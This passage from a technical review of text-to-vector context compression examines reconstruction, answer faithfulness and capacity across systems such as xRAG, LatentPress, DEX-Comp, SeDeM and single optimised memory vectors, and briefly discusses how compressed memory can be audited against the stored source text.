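| 1 sentence | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 5 sentences | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 10 sentences | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Entities kept, all lengths | 28% | 19% |

It is odd that a single vector gets a higher BERTScore on ten sentences than on one. Łajewska and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the bridge's training texts were longer than a sentence. But in their own retrained copy of xRAG, the overlap in exact words fell from 0.19 for one sentence to 0.12 for ten, so the higher BERTScore may reflect a general similarity in topic.

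Dates survived less often than places (22% against 39%), perhaps partly because a model can guess a country from the topic. When one sentence about a woman who married a composer in May 1983 was reconstructed, the date became May 1985 and the composer became a lyricist. The reconstructions also varied greatly with the wording of the request, so the researchers advise against relying on a single prompt.

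### Answers without support in the source

Łajewska and colleagues also checked whether the model's answers were faithful to the source. They used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to split each answer into claims and judge whether the source supported them. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for the first two tasks and BERTScores for the other two.

| Task | Score, no text | Score, xRAG | Score, full text | Claims supported, xRAG | Claims supported, full text |
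|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 52% | 80% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 73% | 78% |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 45% | 93% |
| Summaries of scientific papers | – | 0.80 | 0.83 | 39% | 97% |

With xRAG, the summaries scored only 4% lower on BERTScore than those from the full text, yet the source didn't support most of their claims. BERTScore evidently doesn't detect much of this lack of support. On QuAC, a model with no passage scored 0.83, so a reconstruction score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the text survived.

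### Better reconstructions and better answers

To improve xRAG, the researchers changed the texts used to train the bridge. In one version, the bridge learned first from single sentences, then from tasks in which each sentence had its own vector. A two-step version added a stage between these, in which the model had to restate passages from several sentence vectors at once. The accuracy and support figures below are for HotpotQA with only the relevant paragraphs.

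| Vectors | Training | Word overlap of reconstruction | Correct answers | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per text | Original method | 0.15 | 37.5% | 58% |
| One per text | Single sentences | 0.15 | 42.2% | 62% |
| One per text | Two-step | 0.28 | 40.6% | 45% |
| One per sentence | Original method | 0.08 | 17.4% | 47% |
| One per sentence | Single sentences | 0.09 | 42.3% | 52% |
| One per sentence | Two-step | 0.38 | 46.2% | 58% |

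With one vector per sentence, two-step training also raised the share of preserved entities from 13% to 50%. The retrieval model was frozen throughout, so its embeddings must already have contained much of this information, but the original bridge hadn't passed it on in a form Mistral could write out.

Answers and reconstructions didn't always improve together. Training on single sentences improved the answers but barely changed the reconstructions. Two-step training improved both, but in eight of ten comparisons, covering five datasets and two ways of assigning vectors, it lowered the share of claims in the answers that the source supported.

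### Systems that rival the full text

Several compressors from 2026 give answers about as good as those from the full text, though the comparisons often favour the compressor.

LatentPress, which Xu and colleagues tested on conversations, never turns its vectors back into text when in use. A small network called the writer produces the vectors, and each model that reads them needs its own writer. The writer passes the text through copies of that model's two lowest layers, applies a trained linear map and averages groups of neighbouring positions. The paper's term "reconstruction-free" applies to the system's use but not its training, since the loss for conversations combined reconstruction with matching.

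With Qwen2.5-7B, LatentPress answered 50.4% of questions correctly at a compression ratio of 7.7, compared with 49.0% for the full conversations. Results varied by about 2.4 points between training runs, so the two are effectively tied. With Qwen3-8B, LatentPress did worse than the full conversations.

LatentPress compressed only the assistant's side of these conversations and kept the user's words as ordinary embeddings, which nearest-word projection would recover exactly. The user's words made up roughly a tenth of the text, so at an overall compression ratio of 7.7 they accounted for about four-fifths of the vectors. When Xu and colleagues instead compressed the user's words and kept the assistant's, accuracy fell to 8.7%. They report no test of whether anyone can rebuild the compressed text.

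For long documents, LatentPress compressed everything and learned from questions and answers. The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 47.9 with the full text.

| Training questions | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About conversations | 49.9 | 37.1 | 30.3 |
| From the same kinds of documents as the test | 58.0 | 52.2 | 40.3 |

The model reading the full text had no such training, so its lower score doesn't show that compression helps. Comparing the rows is more informative, because the writer's design, the reader and the compression ratio were the same. Changing the training questions made a difference of 15 points at a ratio of 8. The choice of questions evidently affects what the vectors keep, or at least what the reader can use.

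Guo, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed*, go further towards training for answers alone. Their system, DEX-Comp, compresses retrieved documents sixteenfold, and training adjusts both the compressor and the model that reads its vectors. It has two stages:

1. On questions that the full-context model answers correctly, DEX-Comp learns to match that model's responses.
2. On questions that the full-context model gets wrong, DEX-Comp writes 16 answers to each. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

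Neither stage rewards rebuilding the documents, and the second doesn't test whether the answer came from them. With five documents per question, DEX-Comp averaged 72.5% on five question sets, compared with 70.5% for the model given the full text. But with the same reinforcement learning, the full-text model reached 76.8%, so compression still lowered the average by about four points. Guo and colleagues didn't test reconstruction.

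*Compressing Long Context into Answer-Aligned Memory Embeddings for LLM Inference* (Rahman, Amin and colleagues, 2026) first trains memory embeddings to reconstruct text. A second phase uses three losses, which reward giving the correct answer, matching a model that reads part of the text, and moving the average memory vector towards that model's internal state at the answer. On SQuAD, Llama 3 8B answered 67.0% of questions exactly right with the memory vectors and 62.4% without them.

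However, the 62.4% isn't a score for the full text. In both cases, the model also received a window of the original text centred on the correct answer, which a real system wouldn't be able to locate. Without the window, accuracy with the memory vectors fell to 17.0%. The only evidence about reconstruction is the training loss, about 1.4 per token. If this uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the decoder typically gave the correct token a probability of about 25%.

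Haghifam, Cong and Sun (2026), in *SeDeM*, separate storing a text from using it. Their system takes a model's activations for each 128-token segment and averages them in groups of four, which gives 32 stored vectors. For each question, a selector picks two to eight segments, depending on the dataset. A small network then expands each vector in those segments back into four activations, which enter the reading model partway through its layers.

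SeDeM is first trained to rebuild activations, predict the text from them and match the full-context model. It is then trained to answer correctly and choose the right segments, while still keeping the activations accurate. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, SeDeM beat a version of that model fine-tuned on the full text on three of four question sets. Part of the lead may come from the labels used to train the part that selects segments, which showed where the evidence was.

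Training keeps the expanded activations close to those the model computes from ordinary text, so tools for describing activations might work better on them than on memory slots. But even accurate activations don't guarantee that anyone can recover the exact words. Haghifam and colleagues designed the expansion to help the model answer, not to help a person read the memory.

### Whether better answers make vectors less readable

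To test whether training for answers makes vectors less readable, a study would have to change only the compressor's training loss and measure both answer quality and reconstruction. Three studies changed only the loss, but they measured answer quality and not reconstruction.

In one of them, *Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding*, Serra Ortega, Barsky and colleagues (2026) describe a compressor called Boa. It reads a text in one pass, updating a fixed-size internal state as it goes, and converts every eighth state into keys and values for a frozen model. The table shows the effect of the training goal in each study, but scores aren't comparable between compressors.

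| Compressor | Training goal | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| DEX-Comp, 30 documents | Match all the full-context model's responses | 64.8% |
| DEX-Comp, 30 documents | Match only its correct responses | 67.8% |
| DEX-Comp, 30 documents | Match correct responses, then reward correct answers | 72.0% |
| Answer-aligned embeddings | Reconstruction only | 58.9% |
| Answer-aligned embeddings | Reconstruction, then the three answer losses | 67.0% |
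| Boa | Next-token prediction throughout | 63.2% |
| Boa | Next-token prediction, then matching | 69.0% |

Training directly for good answers improved them in all three cases. On kinds of questions that Boa hadn't trained on, though, matching raised accuracy by less than one point (49.1% to 49.8%). The result for answer-aligned embeddings also needs to be replicated, because four different changes to the system, including choosing memory vectors at random and removing the second phase, gave exactly the same two scores. That would be unlikely if the memory vectors were affecting the answers in those runs.

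Boa did poorly at copying exact phrases, scoring 55.7% on one such dataset at a compression ratio of 8, while the older Activation Beacon scored 75.3%. Serra Ortega and colleagues attribute this to Boa's fixed-size state, a known weakness for copying, rather than to its training loss. They also cite an earlier finding that training compressors to rebuild text interferes with what they need for later tasks. That finding suggests that reconstruction training can make answers worse, but not that training for answers makes text harder to recover.

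The DEX-Comp study offers a small hint of such a loss. Guo and colleagues used the output matrix to project the compression tokens for one passage about the Olympics onto the vocabulary. For PISCO, a compressor trained to match all of the full-context model's responses, the closest words included "Paris" and "Amsterdam". For DEX-Comp, neither name appeared. This is only one passage, so the difference could easily be chance, and DEX-Comp may have stored the names in a form that projection doesn't reveal.

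The xRAG experiments measured both answers and reconstruction, but they changed the training texts rather than the type of loss. Two-step training improved both measures, so better answers don't have to come with worse reconstructions. A trade-off could still exist in a compressor with less spare capacity, or in one whose training never rewards reconstruction.

### Keeping the original text

A practical response is to store the source text beside its vectors, which takes very little extra space. In SeDeM with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the 32 vectors for a 128-token segment would take up about 131,000 bytes at 16 bits per number, while the tokens take up about 270 bytes.

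An auditor can search the source text directly or check the model's claims against it. Łajewska and colleagues checked claims this way and found that most of those in the xRAG summaries lacked support. The auditor can also rerun the compressor and compare the new vectors with the stored ones, which would reveal tampering or a document edited after compression.

But the text shows only what went into the compressor. If the vectors leave out a restriction or alter a date, the stored page will still look correct. A matching set of vectors doesn't show that the compressor is trustworthy either, because a dishonest developer could train it to distort certain texts in the same way every time. A record of which segments SeDeM selected would leave less text to check, but it wouldn't show what the model took from those segments.

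## Single vectors optimised to store one text

One input vector can make a frozen language model reproduce more than a thousand tokens of text, but the vector seems to act more like a trigger for that output than like the text itself supplied as input.

### How much fits into one vector

Kuratov and colleagues train a new vector for each text by prompt tuning. They start from random numbers, allow up to 5,000 steps and stop early if the model predicts every token correctly. For the larger models and longer texts, this takes 10 to 20 minutes per text on an A100 graphics processor.

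To measure what the vector adds to the model's own guesses, the researchers calculate the information gain:

information gain = H(without the vector) − H(with the vector).

H is the sum, over all tokens in the text, of −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the correct token. Suppose the text is "The ferry left Oslo" and the model gives these probabilities:

| Token | Without the vector | Bits | With the vector | Bits |
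|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| ferry | 1/1,024 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| left | 1/16 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Oslo | 1/128 | 7 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The totals are 24 bits and about 0.2 bits, so the information gain is 23.8 bits. Most of it comes from "ferry" and "Oslo", the words the model was least likely to predict.

The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A text counts as stored if the model predicts at least 99% of its tokens correctly with teacher forcing.

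| Kind of text | Longest stored | Extra tokens predicted correctly | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 tokens | 1,094 | 4,866 bits |
| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 tokens | 1,072 | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 623 | 4,541 bits |

The books may have been in the model's training data, but the fan fiction was too new, so memorisation doesn't explain the results. With random words, the longest stored text is half as long but the information gain is only 7% lower, so the limit seems to be on the number of bits stored rather than the number of tokens.

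The vector stored a text completely when the text carried fewer bits than a model's limit. For texts above the limit, it removed a roughly constant amount of uncertainty. With a limit of 4,900 bits, a text of 6,000 bits would still have about 1,100 bits of uncertainty left. The limit for Llama 3.1 8B is about 7% of the 65,536 bits that the vector takes up.

The vector saves space in the model's input, where it takes up one position instead of 1,568. It doesn't save disk space, because it takes up 8,192 bytes, while the text it stores takes up only about 80% of that as plain characters. An ordinary compression program such as zlib would shrink the text by more than half.

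### Many vectors for the same text

Kuratov and colleagues also trained several vectors for the same text, each from a different random start. They used 64-token passages from government reports and a smaller model, Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B. They trained each vector until the model predicted every token correctly. Two vectors for the same passage almost never had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and many pairs were no more similar than vectors for different passages.

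The researchers then took 32 vectors for one passage and tested points on the straight line between each pair. Every line they examined had points where the model made errors, even though the vectors at both ends worked perfectly.

This rules out decoding a new vector by finding the closest entry in a dictionary that lists one vector for each text, because the new vector could easily be closer to the entry for a different text. Making each entry the average of several vectors for its text wouldn't reliably help either, because the average of two working vectors may not work.

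In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found the same scatter in larger models. They trained vectors for the same text from the same starting point, changing only the learning rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the finished vectors were typically 1.5 times as far from each other as from the starting point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the ratio is √2, or about 1.4, when two vectors move equally far in unrelated directions, so the directions here were largely unrelated. Independent random starting points would probably scatter the vectors even more.

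### Regions connected by curves

Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) got more orderly results with a different method in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*. They train two vectors, e and m, and give the model the sequence e, m, m, m and so on, with one position for each token of the text. The model then predicts the whole text in one pass. Its input contains no earlier words, whether correct or generated, so teacher forcing can't help it.

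With Llama 3.1 8B, this method reproduced up to 724 tokens of book text at 99% accuracy. When all the texts shared one m, the limit was 362 tokens. Sharing e and training a separate m for each text also worked, given enough restarts, so either vector can store the text.

A single vector repeated at every position failed even on texts of two tokens. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the model needs a separate vector to absorb attention. A simpler explanation is that attention takes a weighted average of values, which are all the same when every position holds the same vector. In a Llama model, a token's position affects only the weights, so the average is the same everywhere and the model must predict the same token each time. Adding a second vector, e, allows the predictions to differ because the share of attention e receives can vary by position.

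Straight lines between two solutions for the same text failed here too. Mezentsev and Oseledets then looked for curved paths of the form

φ(t) = (1 − t)² p₁ + 2t(1 − t) π + t² p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two solutions. As t goes from 0 to 1, the path runs from the first to the second, bending towards π. They trained π to keep the model's errors low along the whole path. This worked, and the curves were at most 1.2 times as long as the straight lines. The solutions for a text therefore seem to form a connected but bent region, like a crescent, where a straight line between the tips passes outside.

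Solutions for the same text were also almost always closer to each other than to solutions for other texts, so looking up the closest entry might work for these vectors. Kuratov and colleagues used another method and didn't try curves, so their results don't contradict this. Mezentsev and Oseledets also used the same m for all texts and restarts in these tests, which may have kept the solutions closer together.

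A connected region would make it easier to train a compressor that finds such vectors directly. It wouldn't make the vectors easier for a person to read, because a nearby vector for the same text helps only if the person already knows what it stores.

### What 99% accuracy can hide

Kuratov and colleagues describe their reconstructions as lossless, but a threshold of 99% allows 15 errors in 1,568 tokens. Even so few errors can matter a great deal. Tarasov and colleagues trained vectors for 50 book passages to about 99.1% accuracy with teacher forcing, but when Llama 3.1 8B had to write the text from the vector alone, only 0.4% of the tokens matched.

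The model got both of the first two tokens wrong in all 50 passages, then continued from the wrong beginning and never returned to the text. Errors probably occur mostly at the start because later predictions can draw on the correct text before them, while the first has only the vector. When the researchers gave the first two tokens three times as much weight in training, the first was wrong in only 28% of passages, but the second was still wrong in 96%.

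The same paper also reports a far higher figure for free generation, 40%. The difference comes from how completely the training runs had converged:

| Accuracy with teacher forcing | Average errors in 1,568 tokens | Tokens matched in free generation |
|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 15 | 0.4% |
| 99.7% | 4 | 1.3% |
| 99.96% | 0.6 | 40.4% |

Passages average 0.6 errors, so many have none, and the model can reproduce those in full. The rest mostly fail. The standard deviation of the scores supports this. It is 48.6 percentage points, and it would be about 49 if every passage scored either 0 or 100% and the average was 40.4%. The average therefore comes from a mixture of successes and failures, and hardly any passage would score near it.

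To avoid partial failures, Tarasov and colleagues store the text one token at a time:

1. Train the vector until the model predicts the first token correctly.
2. Add the next token of the text, and continue training from the current vector until the model predicts both correctly.
3. Repeat until the model can't predict every token correctly within the allowed number of steps.

With Llama 3.1 8B, this method stored an average of 1,438 tokens at 100% accuracy. Tokens that were harder for the model to predict took more steps to add (rank correlation 0.59), which agrees with the finding that the number of bits limits how much text the vector can store.

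An appendix to the paper reports that ordinary free generation from these vectors matched only about 68% of the tokens for Llama and 70% for the smaller Pythia 1.4B. The main text, however, says that 100% accuracy with teacher forcing guarantees perfect free generation. In principle it should, because a model that makes no errors always continues from the correct text.

The cause is numerical. Training stops as soon as the correct token scores even slightly higher than the runner-up. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends on the length of the text, which is fixed during training but grows during free generation. A tiny change can put the wrong token ahead, and every token after it may be wrong too.

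Tarasov and colleagues tried requiring the correct token to have a clear lead over the others, with extra weight in training for tokens that didn't yet have one. This restored 100% accuracy in free generation, but the average stored length fell to 700 tokens. They prefer to make generation use the same calculation as training, which recovered most of the lost tokens without shortening the stored text.

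### Whether the model can use the stored text

Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, trained one vector for each of 60 short passages in English and Spanish, the longest set averaging 237 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed every passage from its vector. But without fine-tuning the model, Sastre and Rosá couldn't get it to use the stored information for anything except reconstruction.

Tarasov and colleagues used HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings for a short description. They trained a vector to store each description, then put it in front of the description itself. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. A vector that merely repeated the description should have done little harm, because the model still had all the text it needed. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 43.3%.

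When the researchers replaced the description with its vector, the smaller SmolLM2 1.7B's score fell from 52% to 35%. These figures include only the descriptions that the vectors stored perfectly, about 98% of them, so imperfect storage can't explain the fall. The 35% is 10 points above chance, but even that margin may not come from the vector, since some endings are implausible whatever the description says.

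The other main test was MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Each prompt contained five worked examples followed by a question, and the model had to write its answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Vector in the input | Correct answers | Answers in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 100% |
| Random | 62.7% | 100% |
| Stores the worked examples | 48.1% | 100% |
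| Stores the examples and the question | 0% | 0% |

The result with the random vector shows that an unfamiliar input alone doesn't cause the collapse. But the 0% is hard to interpret, because training makes the model recite the stored prompt straight after the vector. If no text followed the vector in the condition that scored 0%, the model would have started by repeating the first worked example, and a program that extracts answers would have found none.

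The model answered 63% of the questions when the vector was random, so it must have had them as text. The two conditions may therefore have differed in more than the vector. The HellaSwag results are clearer evidence of harm because the text was present with and without the vector, although Tarasov and colleagues report no random-vector test for that benchmark.

### Finding the cause in the early layers

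In some layers, later positions give the trained vector up to 60% of their attention, but a large share isn't unusual for the first position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary token that marks the start of a text gets about 71% on average, while the trained vector gets about 38%. The harm is therefore probably not caused by the vector leaving too little attention for the actual text.

To find the cause, Tarasov and colleagues blocked all attention to the vector in chosen layers and left the rest of the model unchanged. They did this in three ways, measuring both reconstruction and HellaSwag accuracy:

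- **One layer at a time.** Blocking one of the earliest layers sharply reduced reconstruction but didn't reduce HellaSwag accuracy, and if anything raised it slightly. Blocking one of the late layers, where the vector gets the most attention, changed little.
- **From the first layer upwards.** HellaSwag accuracy returned to its normal level once the first several layers were blocked, even though the vector could still receive attention in all the later ones. Reconstruction got worse as more layers were blocked.
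- **From the last layer downwards.** HellaSwag accuracy stayed low until the blocking reached the early layers.

Attention to the vector in the early layers was enough to cause the harm, even when attention to it in the late layers was blocked. Without early-layer attention, the harm disappeared. The early layers probably copy information from the vector into the positions of the text, and those altered activations then pass up through the model whether or not later layers attend to the vector again. Pythia 1.4B and SmolLM2 1.7B showed the same pattern.

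The early layers also supply what the model needs to reconstruct the text, so blocking them doesn't let the model work normally and still keep the stored text. The experiments show where the vector starts to harm the model, but not what it changes there.

### Steering or meaning

Tarasov and colleagues conclude that perfect reconstruction can come from "brittle steering", in which the vector pushes the model into producing the right tokens without giving it the content in a form it can use for other tasks.

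In one experiment, they replaced the weights in all of SmolLM2 1.7B's layers with random numbers, keeping only its trained input embeddings and output matrix. A single vector could still store 148 tokens, compared with 335 in the normal model. The random layers had learned nothing about language, so the vector can't have worked by conveying the text's meaning to them.

The vectors for a normal model may still contain some meaning. Mezentsev and Oseledets had a model write ten continuations for each of 50 book passages, then trained a vector for each continuation. Vectors for continuations of the same passage were closer together than vectors for continuations of different passages, even when the texts were equally similar. The vectors seem to reflect something about the context as well as the exact tokens, though the measures of text similarity may have missed shared features such as style.

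In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) trained the same kind of e and m vectors for texts and their paraphrases. In two-dimensional plots, the m vectors for paraphrases of the same text formed clusters, while the e vectors clustered only weakly. Pushing e towards a standard vector for the text's meaning spoiled the reconstruction. But they could make the similarities between e vectors follow the similarities in meaning between texts without losing accuracy.

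The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers compared texts in groups of six, which gives only 15 pairs, and each vector has 2,048 numbers to adjust. Many different vectors work for each text, so it shouldn't be hard to find six with suitable similarities. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model can use the arrangement.

Tarasov and colleagues tried a more direct way to make the vectors usable, adding a penalty when the model's activations differed from those it has when reading the text normally. They then had SmolLM2 reproduce 16 short passages from their vectors and keep writing. A language-model judge rated 10 of the continuations coherent with the penalty and 8 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model had also just written out each passage before continuing it, so it could have relied on that text instead of the vector.

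For Llama 3.1 8B, a similar penalty on the first four layers raised the average stored length from 1,438 to 1,795 tokens, so keeping activations closer to normal doesn't have to reduce capacity. The paper doesn't report whether the penalty also prevented the fall in HellaSwag accuracy.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that training a vector only to reproduce a text doesn't make the text usable for other tasks. This is unsurprising, because in training the text always comes straight after the vector, so the vector has to both supply the content and make the model start reciting it. The loss doesn't reward the model for doing anything else with the content.

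Someone inspecting such a vector may be able to recover the text just by running the model and reading what it recites. But the text doesn't fully describe the vector's effects, because adding the vector to the same text changed many of the model's HellaSwag answers. Since many vectors store the same text, a dishonest developer might be able to choose one that also changes the model's behaviour in a particular way. No one tried to train such a vector in these studies.

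### Whether this applies to trained compressors

Trained compressors are less likely than single optimised vectors to rely on pure steering. *When Less is More* notes that they are usually trained to predict the text that comes next as well as to reconstruct the original. In the in-context autoencoder, a separate marker signals reconstruction, so the slots themselves don't have to make the model recite. One compressor also has to handle every text, so it can't search for a new solution each time.

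The results also differ. Models can answer questions using memory slots, and Ye and colleagues found that a separately trained decoder could read their own compressor's vectors, so those vectors don't work with only one model. The evidence is weaker for the two older compressors they tested.

Optimising separately for each text can still produce a usable result. In *Latent Context Compilation*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) train a temporary set of added weights to compress one text, then discard those weights and keep only the compression tokens' keys and values. During training, the model has to repeat the text when asked, and also respond to unrelated instructions as it would with the full text in its input. The second task penalises compression tokens that disrupt the model's normal behaviour.

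At a compression ratio of 16, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about the stored texts better with Li and colleagues' method than with the alternatives they tested, and its performance on general tasks stayed about the same. This suggests that the training goal matters more than whether optimisation is done separately for each text. But Li and colleagues also used many more compression tokens per text, stored activations from every layer, and tested only five texts from each standard dataset. A fair test of the training goal would add the unrelated instructions to the training of a single input vector and change nothing else.

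Some of the concern does apply to trained compressors. *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (2025) reports that training a compressor to reconstruct text made it worse at later tasks. The paper argues that reconstruction uses capacity on tokens those tasks don't need, and that it interferes with learning to predict text, because the gradients of the two objectives soon become nearly orthogonal.

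The second reason is weak. If g₁ is the gradient for reconstruction and g₂ the gradient for prediction, a small step of size η that improves reconstruction changes the prediction loss by about −η g₁·g₂. When the gradients are orthogonal, this is zero, so the step barely affects prediction. It would interfere with prediction only if the gradients pointed in opposing directions or the step were too large for this approximation. Competition for limited capacity is a more plausible explanation. It would leave a compressor with less useful information, but it would not make its vectors mere triggers for recitation.
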